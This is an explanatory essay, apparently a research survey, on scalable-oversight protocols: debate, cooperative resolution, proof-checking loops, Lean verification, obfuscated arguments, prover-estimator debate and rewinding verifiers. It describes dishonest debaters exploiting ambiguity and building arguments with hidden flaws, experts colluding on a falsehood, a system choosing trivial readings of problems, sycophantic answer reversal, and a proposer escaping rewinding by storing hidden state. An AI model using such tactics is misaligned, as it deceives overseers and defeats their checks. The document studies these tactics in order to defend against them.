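If a judge is too weak to decide between two experts' arguments, it may be better for the experts to resolve the disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow this idea from human mediation. They argue that debate rewards models for persuading the judge, which is not the same as finding the truth. In their protocol, two AI experts begin with different answers. Each turn, both experts identify the crux, meaning the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a verdict.

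Some simple mathematics shows when this should work. Suppose that one of the two answers is right, and that a judge faced with two experts who still disagree picks the right one with probability q. In a debate nobody may concede, so the judge's accuracy is q. Let T be the probability that the experts agree on the right answer, and W the probability that they agree on the wrong one. If the judge always accepts what they agree on, its accuracy is

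$$T+(1-T-W)\,q$$

For a judge who can only guess, q is ½, and cooperation beats debate whenever T is greater than W, meaning the experts are more likely to talk each other into the truth than out of it. As the judge improves, q rises and cooperation's advantage shrinks.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly scientific and academic, where exactly one of the two experts was right at first. The weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 62.1% with the cooperative protocol, 57.0% after reading two independent consultancies, and 49.2% with debate. Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strengths on only one pair of experts, and there the stronger judges did slightly better with debate, as the formula would predict. The models were already old when the paper appeared, and newer ones might behave differently.

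The judges contributed almost nothing to the cooperative result. The experts agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The score of 62.1% is therefore close to the share of disputes in which the mistaken expert conceded. Always following the stronger expert would have scored 64.6%, but a judge would need to know which expert was stronger.

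Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and competent, and say that debate and their own protocol are similarly vulnerable if one of them isn't. But cooperation seems riskier, because if two experts agree on a falsehood, the judge has no objection to examine. In a debate, somebody still has a reason to point out the deception. The search for a crux would also be useful in an adversarial protocol, because it gives the judge a single disputed step to check. Elasky and colleagues' version of debate is already partly cooperative, since the critic can agree with the proposer and both can win.

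### Judging answers and judging arguments

Faulty tasks can make a judge look less accurate than it is. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate but only 30% when they saw a program alone. Faulty tasks turned out to explain much of this result. One description asked for a series as long as the number of days in a date range, counting both end dates. The first to the tenth of January should therefore give ten days, but the test's expected answer was nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge agreed, so all three were scored as wrong. A later review found problems in 57% of the tasks, most often a description with more than one reasonable meaning. Lakatos's teacher wanted people to agree on their terms before arguing about counterexamples, and researchers likewise need to settle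 what a task means before they measure a judge's accuracy on it.

Mathematics problems with a single final answer cause a deeper difficulty, because a proposer can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Elasky and colleagues tried debates on such problems but left them out of their main experiments for this reason. In one problem about sequences, the proposer assumed without proof that a certain expression is largest when the sequence falls in equal steps. The critic accepted this and went on to check the arithmetic. The final number was right, so the benchmark counted the answer as correct, although nobody had justified the step it depended on. To test whether the models had memorized the answers, Elasky and colleagues collected olympiad problems from the previous few months. The models still reached right answers through steps that made no sense.

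A valid objection to a step may then say little about the answer. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right, that every wrong answer has a faulty step behind it, and that 40% of the right answers do too. If a critic proves that a step is faulty, the probability that the answer is nevertheless right is

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.4}{0.7\times 0.4+0.3}\approx 48\%$$

A judge who rejects every answer with a proven fault would reject 40% of the right ones. If told to consider only the final answer, the judge would often have to side with the proposer against a correct critic. Lakatos's distinction between local and global counterexamples applies here too.

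Often a supervisor can only tell whether an answer is right by checking the argument for it, though a right answer with a bad argument may be good enough for a supervisor who only needs a number. Elasky and colleagues suggest grading mathematics with a rubric, a list of specific things that a sound solution has to establish. Each item is a small claim that the critic can attack and the judge can decide separately, so a valid objection counts against the item it refutes even when the final answer is correct.

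## The revision: what the proposer does after a counterexample

In most debate protocols the answer stays fixed, so nobody has to work out what should replace a refuted claim. The template lets the proposer revise the claim. The revision may be better, or it may only get past the critic. A formula for prime numbers illustrates how to tell the difference.

### A formula that stops giving primes

Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 on. The first values are 41, 43, 47 and 53, and a proposer who tried the first forty would find forty primes. A critic then names n = 40:

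$$40^2+40+41=1681=41\times 41$$

The easiest repair is to exclude 40, but the new version fails at n = 41, which gives 41 × 43. If the proposer excludes 41 as well, the claim fails at 44, which gives 43 × 47. The proposer could instead restrict the claim to n below 40. That version is true, and a judge can check it by testing forty numbers, but it is much weaker because it covers only those forty numbers instead of infinitely many.

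A better repair starts from the reason for the failure. The formula equals n(n + 1) + 41, so if 41 divides n or n + 1, it divides the whole value. This accounts for 40 and 41 and correctly predicts failures at 81 and 82. The proposer might now claim that the formula gives a prime unless 41 divides n or n + 1. But 44 refutes this version too, because the formula's value can be composite without being divisible by 41.

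The numbers 40, 41 and 44 are 40 plus 0, 1 and 4, which are all squares. Some algebra shows that the pattern continues for every whole number k:

$$(40+k^2)^2+(40+k^2)+41=(k^2-k+41)(k^2+k+41)$$

Both factors are at least 41, so the formula fails whenever n is 40 plus a square, and no finite list of exceptions can make the original claim true. The equation also predicts failures at 49, 56, 65 and 76, which the critic never mentioned, and the formula does fail at all four.

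Suppose the proposer now claims that these are the only exceptions. The claim holds for every n up to 80 but fails at 81, which gives 41 × 163. The equation explains why some values aren't prime, but it doesn't show that all the others are. The proposer can keep only the claim that the equation proves, that the formula fails when n is 40 plus any square.

### Tests of an honest revision

These attempts suggest three tests. An honest revision keeps most of the original cases, explains why the counterexample failed, and holds on new cases that the proposer didn't use to make it. Restricting the claim to numbers below 40 gives up nearly all the cases. Excluding only 40 keeps nearly all of them but explains nothing. The version about multiples of 41 keeps most cases and explains two failures, but fails at 44. A false revision can also pass all three tests for a while, as the claim about squares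 did up to 80.

How much a revision loses depends on what the supervisor wanted to know. A supervisor who needs ten primes loses nothing if the proposer restricts the claim to n below 40. The judge should therefore compare each version with both the previous version and the supervisor's question.

The judge should also pick the new cases, after the proposer has committed to its claim. If the proposer had already computed the first eighty values and found that the square pattern fits them, its success on those values would show little. Six of the twenty numbers from 81 to 100 refute the claim about squares, so a judge who tried three of the twenty at random would have about a 68% chance of refuting it.

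Lakatos later put a similar test at the centre of his philosophy of science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a radical revision of Popper's criterion for telling science from non-science. Lakatos thought that the simplest versions of Popper's view made too much of the history of science look irrational, because many scientists had held on to refuted theories. He therefore judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a core of assumptions, which scientists protect by adjusting their other assumptions. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right, and degenerating if they only accommodate known failures.

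Excluding 40, then 41, then 44 is degenerating in this sense, while the square pattern was progressive until 81. A judge can't see this from a single version, which is one reason to keep a record of all of them. But Lakatos's distinction is about whether an idea is worth pursuing, not whether it is true. It also doesn't tell a judge when to stop, because a degenerating programme can recover, so the template needs its limit on the number of versions.

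### Systems that check and revise their own proofs

AI systems for mathematics already revise their proofs, but they usually don't revise the claim they are proving. A competition problem gives the claim to be proved, and the system keeps repairing its proof until a checker accepts it.

Huang and Yang built such a loop from prompts alone in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025). The model writes a solution and then tries to improve it, which gives it more room to reason, since Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its reasoning budget on the first attempt. The same model, prompted as a verifier, then lists the problems it finds and sorts them into critical errors and justification gaps. A critical error breaks the argument, so the verifier ignores any later steps that depend on it. At a justification gap, the verifier treats the objection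 as local, in Lakatos's sense, by assuming that the step's conclusion is true and checking whether the rest follows.

The model then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia also has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all of which use Gemini. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) bases this design on the observation that a model can often recognise flaws it overlooked while writing once it sees the finished answer without the reasoning that produced it. The paper compares Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system without this loop, on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

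| Problems | Model | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |
| International Mathematics Competition 2025, for university students | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% | 94.5% |
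| Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved | Gemini Deep Think | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

The gains are large, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of revision. Without the loop, each model wrote 32 solutions per olympiad problem and chose the best. With the loop, the model also had a second round of thinking, and Huang and Yang ran the whole process several times to get a correct solution. The last row favours Aletheia because Feng and colleagues chose problems it had solved. But Deep Think used about twice as much computation on those problems, so Aletheia's advantage there doesn't come simply from more computation.

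The loop also makes a system more likely to report failure. On PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the questions, and more than 82% of its answers were correct. This helps a supervisor with little time, but some wrong proofs still pass its checks. On FirstProof, ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research, two runs each answered the same six problems. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted accepted at least one answer. However, three of the twelve answers were flawed, inadequate or based on a misreading of the question, although all twelve had passed the system's checks.

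Later systems work on a larger scale. *Bolzano* (2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts on open problems, but people still have to assess the results. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) comes closer to Lakatos because its system also revises the claim. It looks for where a proof uses a condition, then tests how far the result extends. Lakatos's teacher did this by hand when he noticed that Cauchy's proof never uses convexity. In nine of its ten investigations of Erdős problems, the 2026 system started from questions already answered and looked for simpler proofs or more general results.

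### Giving way to a wrong objection

A proposer that revises in response to every objection will also revise correct answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured this in two small models, one Qwen and one Llama. Pushback led them to replace 42–43% of their correct first answers with wrong ones, while the same pushback led them to correct only 12.5–14% of their wrong first answers.

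Whether pushback helps then depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be that share, f the chance that the model abandons a right answer, and r the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Accuracy rises only if

$$(1-a)\,r > a f,\quad\text{that is,}\quad a<\frac{r}{r+f}$$

With these figures, pushing back on every answer would make either model less accurate unless fewer than about 23–25% of its first answers were right. A critic that objects mostly to wrong answers would do better, but even the strong code critics that Deng and colleagues tested objected to at least a fifth of the correct programs.

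Larger models have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and false counter-claims reversed 13–27.5% of correct judgments. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven more recent models, replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection to separate its effect from the model's ordinary inconsistency. On arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any new work. A single rate of changed answers would count both as the same behaviour. Adding a written derivation to a model's earlier answer could make the model less likely to abandon that answer, whether it was right or wrong, so a detailed argument may make a proposer harder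 to correct.

The wording of the objection seems to matter. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its correct answers when asked whether it was sure. It abandoned none when a critique addressed only the structure of its reasoning and didn't tell it that it had been wrong. The test used only 20 correct answers per model, so the true rate with the structural critique could be as high as about 14%. But the result supports having the critic name a faulty step or case without judging the whole answer.

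*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a correct answer when the user offers no new information and correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Training a model against the first can weaken the second, so developers need to measure both. The template reduces the risk by having the judge or a program check the objection before the proposer revises anything. Similarly, in Huang and Yang's loop, an optional review deletes false complaints, and the model can disagree with any that remain. If it does, it should rewrite the passage more clearly, as an author might after a referee misunderstands a paper.

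### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even when the claim seems fixed, a proposer can change it by choosing how to read it. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind researchers ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked as open on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's verifier let through 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians then reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

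| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a question Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

A verifier of that time missed the flaws in 137 answers, though Feng and colleagues note that the Gemini model available a month or two later was much stronger. The 50 answers in the middle row, about four in five of the valid proofs, answered the wrong question, often a trivial one, so a better check of the reasoning would not have caught them. Of the 13 meaningful answers, nine were to problems that already had solutions in the literature, and only four appeared to be new.

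Many of the misreadings were understandable, because nobody had told Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's website uses and some technical terms have several legitimate meanings. But Feng and colleagues also found that it tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even where an expert would see that nobody could have meant it. This resembles monster-barring, except that the meaning changes before anyone objects. A critic that accepts the proposer's reading will find nothing wrong with the proof.

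Sometimes the question itself is faulty. Erdős misstated problem 75 in a paper, and Bloom's website copied the mistake. Aletheia solved the problem as written, and Feng and colleagues learned of the mistake only when they consulted outside experts. An AI system also solved problem 728, with a proof in Lean, but the website's wording was vague and Erdős's intention unclear, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). In such cases, someone has to decide what the question should be before anyone can judge the answer.

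### What a proof checker leaves to people

AI systems now often provide proofs in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records, for example, that in August 2026 OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems, with Lean proofs for all of them. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that the proof follows from the stated definitions and axioms. A judge then doesn't need to read the proof, and experts don't need to argue about whether a step has enough detail, as they did over one of Aletheia's solutions, which four mathematicians accepted and a fifth rejected.

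The kernel can't check that the formal statement means what people think it means. According to Lean's reference manual, people can rely on a proof only if the statement has the intended meaning and they trust the libraries the proof uses. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A short, natural-looking Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so setting all three to 0 refutes it.

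Someone would notice this mistake quickly, because the statement is false and Lean would never accept a proof of it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can be true and provable, leaving no counterexample for a critic to find. For example, `largest` wrongly returns 0 for the list `[-3, -1]`. If the formal claim is that its result is at least as large as every number in the list, the faulty function satisfies the claim for every list, and Lean would accept a correct proof. The claim leaves out the requirement that the result be one of the numbers in the list.

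Comparing the formal statement with the intended one can take a lot of work. When the company Axiom had an AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the post on Xena, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it. The proof is some evidence, since an error in the definitions might have made the statement false, but it gives less protection against a statement that is too weak.

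Sometimes the Lean file doesn't contain the main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that the code did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

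The comparison can require a lot of expertise, as OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory shows. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI presented a Lean proof that a quantum version of it exists mathematically. A committee of five experts examined the result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in an early statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

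In a later statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. Lean can't detect either problem.

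A less expert judge could not have written those tests, but a critic might help by naming a property that the intended claim implies and the formal one might not. For `largest`, the critic could ask the proposer to prove that the result always appears in the list. Lean can check the proof if the proposer finds one, and otherwise the judge knows which part of the question remains unanswered.

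## Long arguments and flaws that nobody can locate

A weak judge can often settle a dispute about one short step, such as what a function returns for `[-3, -1]`. But a long argument may have thousands of steps, and someone has to find the faulty one before the judge can rule on it. Irving and colleagues leave that search to the debaters. In recursive debate, the proposer splits its claim into subclaims, and the critic picks one to challenge as false. The proposer then splits that subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach one simple enough for the judge to settle.

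### Reading one branch of an argument

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose a proposer claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. The proposer must also say how many are in each half of the range. The two numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong, and the critic picks a half with a wrong count.

```
0–15: 7 primes
├── 0–7: 4
└── 8–15: 3            critic picks this
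    ├── 8–11: 1
    └── 12–15: 2       critic picks this
        ├── 12–13: 1
        └── 14–15: 1   critic picks this
            ├── 14: 0
            └── 15: 1  critic picks this; judge finds 15 = 3 × 5
```

The full tree has 31 claims. The judge reads nine of them, checks four additions and tests one number. For a range of 2²⁰ numbers, about a million, the full tree would have about two million claims and the judge would read 41. The same method works for a long calculation. The proposer gives the result and the state of the calculation halfway through, the critic says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

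Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, this makes debate powerful enough to solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. For each such problem, some judge that runs in polynomial time gets the right answer if both debaters play optimally. The proof extends the pattern $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$, in which the proposer chooses x, the critic chooses y and the judge computes H. Every PSPACE problem can be written in this form if the two sides may alternate a polynomial number of times.

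The weak point is the assumption of optimal play. To pick the right half of a range, the critic has to know how many primes each half actually contains. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always knows, but real AI systems have limited computing power.

### Errors that both sides know about but can't find

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI in 2019 looked for ways for non-expert judges to get correct answers from experts. People debated physics questions in front of human judges. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that dishonest debaters dodged questions and made ambiguous statements, then chose whichever meaning suited them later. The researchers found rules that dealt with these tricks. One rule, for instance, counters ambiguity by letting the critic question a saved copy of the debater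 from the moment it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it can't adjust its answer.

The researchers had no rule against another tactic. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. The researchers called this an obfuscated argument.

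Prime numbers are an example. If p is an odd prime, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. More reliable tests of this kind show that RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, isn't prime either, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It splits the numbers between 1 and RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these subclaims is false, but a critic that could reliably pick a false one at every stage could factor the number. If the critic guesses wrong, the debate moves to a true subclaim and the proposer wins.

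The critic could present the primality test as its own argument. The judge would then need a proof that the test is reliable, and the dishonest proposer could say that some step of this proof is wrong but that it doesn't know which. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is correct, and the two sides disagree about whether it probably contains an error. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the critic might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could see no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

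A debater can construct a long argument whose flaw nobody can locate. It picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then repeats the process. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Honest arguments were also long, and two of them had reached 20 to 30 claims when less than half the argument tree was complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on the final claims, which is hard for a non-expert.

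Lakatos's distinction between global and local counterexamples helps explain when obfuscation matters. A global counterexample refutes the claim without locating the faulty step, so a judge who runs `largest` on `[-3, -1]` doesn't have to read the argument. If the critic has no global counterexample that the judge can check, it needs a local one, which it may be unable to find in an obfuscated argument. Recursive debate in its basic form makes this worse, because the critic must always choose a subclaim, even if it has another way to refute the claim.

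Random checking is unlikely to find a rare flaw in a long argument. If one step in a thousand is wrong, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws. The argument must be either short compared with the computing power available or robust, meaning that its conclusion is true unless many of its steps are wrong.

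### Writing out every step

One response is to give up recursion and have the proposer write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat human judgement as a black box that answers yes or no to short questions. Their basic protocol has three steps:

1. The proposer writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Where a step depends on human judgement, the proposer predicts what the person would say.
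2. The critic points to one step that it thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking for at most one human judgement.

An honest critic can find an error by going through the steps in order, so it needs little more computing power than solving the problem would take. It wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

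People don't always agree, so a second version uses probabilities. For example, a researcher asks an AI system to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The proposer excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If the critic objects, the judge asks people and compares their answers with the prediction. This version works only if small errors in the predictions don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If every prediction is off by at most δ, the probability of a final yes must change by at most Kδ. The number of judgements then depends on K and not on the length of the argument. But the published formula gives about 20 million judgements even for K = 1, so it describes how the number grows with K rather than how many judgements anyone would collect in practice.

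A related question is how much of a debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that lets the judge always reach the right verdict. Take a calculation made up of s simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names a gate that is wrong. The judge reads the gate's location, which takes log₂ s bits, then its output and its two inputs. The total is

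$$\log_2 s + 3$$

For about a million gates, this is 23 bits. The same method works on the judge's own calculation in an ordinary debate. The proposer writes out the calculation, and the critic points to an error in it. Every problem in PSPACE therefore needs only O(log n) bits, or at most a constant times log n, for an input of n bits. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which is slightly larger because the judge may also have a limited amount of advice for each input length.

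The judge can't do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, deciding after each one where to look next, can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions across all possible debates. A question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input therefore requires at least about log₂ n queries. The paper says that a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is close to the minimum for an input of that length. If the judge's calculation takes n² gates, the formula above gives about 43. Both numbers are tiny, but they don't measure how hard each bit is for a person to assess. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help against obfuscation.

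The main limitation of writing everything out is length. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps by using patterns it learned from its training data, while an argument that people can follow might be as long as the training data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this makes recursion attractive. Suppose an AI system's solution has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. Writing everything out takes a million steps, but if the proposer explains only the step that the critic disputes, it writes about 2,000. However, if neither debater knows which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

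*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also discusses a partial remedy, in which the critic challenges the proposer to solve similar subproblems whose answers the critic already knows. For RSA-2048, the critic could multiply two large primes of its own and ask which range contains a factor. If the proposer can't say, its claims about the ranges for RSA-2048 deserve no trust. This works only when the critic can invent suitable subproblems, which isn't always possible.

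### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer requires the critic to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version. The critic becomes an estimator, which only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. It may also specify how the subclaims are related, for example that exactly one of them is false. The proposer then chooses a subclaim to examine and labels its estimate too high, too low or about right.

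In the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim. Suppose the estimator gave it a 90% chance of being true and the proposer says that this is too high. If the subclaim turns out to be false, the proposer gains 0.9, and if it is true, the proposer loses 0.1. When the estimate is accurate, these cancel out on average:

$$0.1\times 0.9-0.9\times 0.1=0$$

No human is involved in earlier rounds. A random draw from the estimator's own probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and the proposer gains if it correctly predicted how the estimates for the claim and its subclaims would disagree.

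Now suppose that the proposer divides a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither side knows which one is false. The estimator judges that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with the main claim being false. Whichever subclaim the proposer chooses, the estimate is probably off by only 0.1, and if the proposer divides that subclaim into ten in the same way, the next estimate will probably be off by only 0.01. Since the proposer doesn't know where the error is, it can't gain much by challenging the estimates.

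Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this defence works in general. For any proposer, there is an estimator whose probabilities the proposer can distinguish from the truth by only a small margin on average. The estimator needs more computing power than the proposer, by a factor that includes q·2^(3q) for q subclaims. That term is 128 for two subclaims but about 10.7 billion for ten, so the proposer has to split each claim into very few parts.

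An honest proposer now has a harder time. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one of ten true subclaims is false, and each of its estimates will again be off by only 0.1. To guarantee that an honest proposer comes out ahead, the argument has to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being different from the truth, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

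for some small number ρ. The original version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers found the error, fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own, and became authors of the new version.

An argument is stable when many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Suppose the claim is that most of 300 studies show that a drug works, and 200 of them do. The claim fails only if at least 50 of those 200 are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 200ε, and the chance that 50 or more are wrong is at most 200ε/50 = 4ε. So ρ is 4, even if the errors tend to occur together. In a chain of ten steps that all have to be right, the chance of a wrong conclusion can be as high as 10ε, so ρ is 10.

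The protocol guarantees an honest proposer an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. If a chain of T steps, all of them necessary, is repeatedly halved, then ρ is 2 and d is log₂ T, so the guaranteed reward is only 1/(2T). To keep a dishonest proposer's reward below that, the estimator needs computing power that grows roughly with T², whereas writing out the whole chain takes only T steps. By these bounds, the protocol saves no computation on an argument that fails if any step fails, but it can save a lot when the conclusion rests on plenty of overlapping evidence.

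The honest proposer must also know the answer to every subclaim it introduces. If it doesn't, or if it can find only unstable arguments, it may lose even though it is right. The protocol can't distinguish an unstable true argument from an obfuscated false one, so it accepts neither. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it safer to reject a true argument than to accept a false one. This doesn't settle whether training would produce estimators this good.

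### Doing without an honest opponent

All these protocols need one AI system that is willing and able to oppose the other's false claims. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two systems may not be equally capable and that both may be untruthful. They ask what a judge can verify with only the proposer.

Computer scientists have long known that a weak checker can verify enormous calculations by questioning one untrusted party. But the classic methods need a precise mathematical description of the calculation, and nobody has one for human judgement. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that the general problem can't be solved efficiently without one. For example, if a conclusion depends on a million human judgements all being "yes" and the proposer misreports one, only the critic can spare the judge from checking them all.

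Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust calculations. A calculation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. Suppose the proposer lists all the judgements it used and reports a false result. If it did the rest of the calculation correctly, more than a fraction ε of the listed judgements must be wrong, because otherwise the result would have been right. A judge who checks t of them at random therefore misses every error with probability at most

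$$(1-\varepsilon)^t\le e^{-\varepsilon t}$$

About 1/ε random checks reduce the chance of missing every error to 37%, and 3/ε reduce it to 5%. For ε = 0.1, reaching 5% takes about 30 checks, whether the calculation used a thousand judgements or a billion. In a robust calculation, a false result requires so many errors that random checks will probably hit one, so the judge doesn't have to search for them.

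The judge must also check that the proposer used the listed judgements correctly and didn't change the list after learning which ones the judge would check. The rest of the calculation contains no human judgement, so the classic methods can verify it. To prevent changes to the list, Chen and colleagues have the proposer send a kind of checksum in advance. When later questions depend on earlier answers through d levels, the number of checks grows to roughly d/ε, but a version that relies on cryptography brings it back to about 1/ε.

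Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to assume robustness when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much. They add that asking several people and taking the majority answer can often make a task robust. This helps against random mistakes, but it doesn't make a chain of reasoning robust. Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and five people judge each one. Three wrong answers on the same step, out of 5,000, are enough to reverse the conclusion. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those three, the judge would need to check more than 3,000 answers.

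Two alternatives avoid the assumption of robustness. Chen and colleagues show that a single query is enough if the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, and a database can be converted into one. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) instead has the source sign its answers so that the proposer can't forge them. Both methods suit databases better than human judgement, because there is little reason to think that human judgement follows a low-degree polynomial, and somebody would still have to give every answer before signing it.

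### Rewinding the proposer

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make the method for robust calculations more efficient by using the developer's control over the computer that runs the proposer. The proposer works out its full list of judgements but doesn't send it. The verifier, a program acting for the judge, saves the proposer's state at that point and requests one entry. It then restores the saved state and requests another. The restored state contains no record of the earlier request, so the proposer can't adjust its second answer to fit its first. This has the same effect as having the proposer write down the whole list before the first request.

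This needs about 1/ε human judgements, no matter how the questions depend on one another, and it doesn't need cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider avoiding cryptography an advantage because AI results are calling cryptographic assumptions into question. But the guarantee fails if the proposer can store information anywhere the verifier doesn't reset. An AI agent with access to files, email or another running program might be able to do that.

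Guan and colleagues ran their test on images of handwritten digits. In an earlier experiment by Irving and colleagues, a small classifier identified a digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. Guan and colleagues used a similar classifier in place of human judgement. The calculation was to show it many random sets of six pixels from one image and check whether most of its answers agreed with a proposed digit.

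The number of answers ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the median number that the verifier checked stayed between 74 and 80, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. This follows from the formula above, because about 31% of the answers for a typical image had to be wrong to change the result, and $0.69^{77}$ is less than $2^{-41}$. An image for which only an eighth of the answers had to be wrong would need more than 200 checks. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the calculation directly, while the proposer took about 60 times as long.

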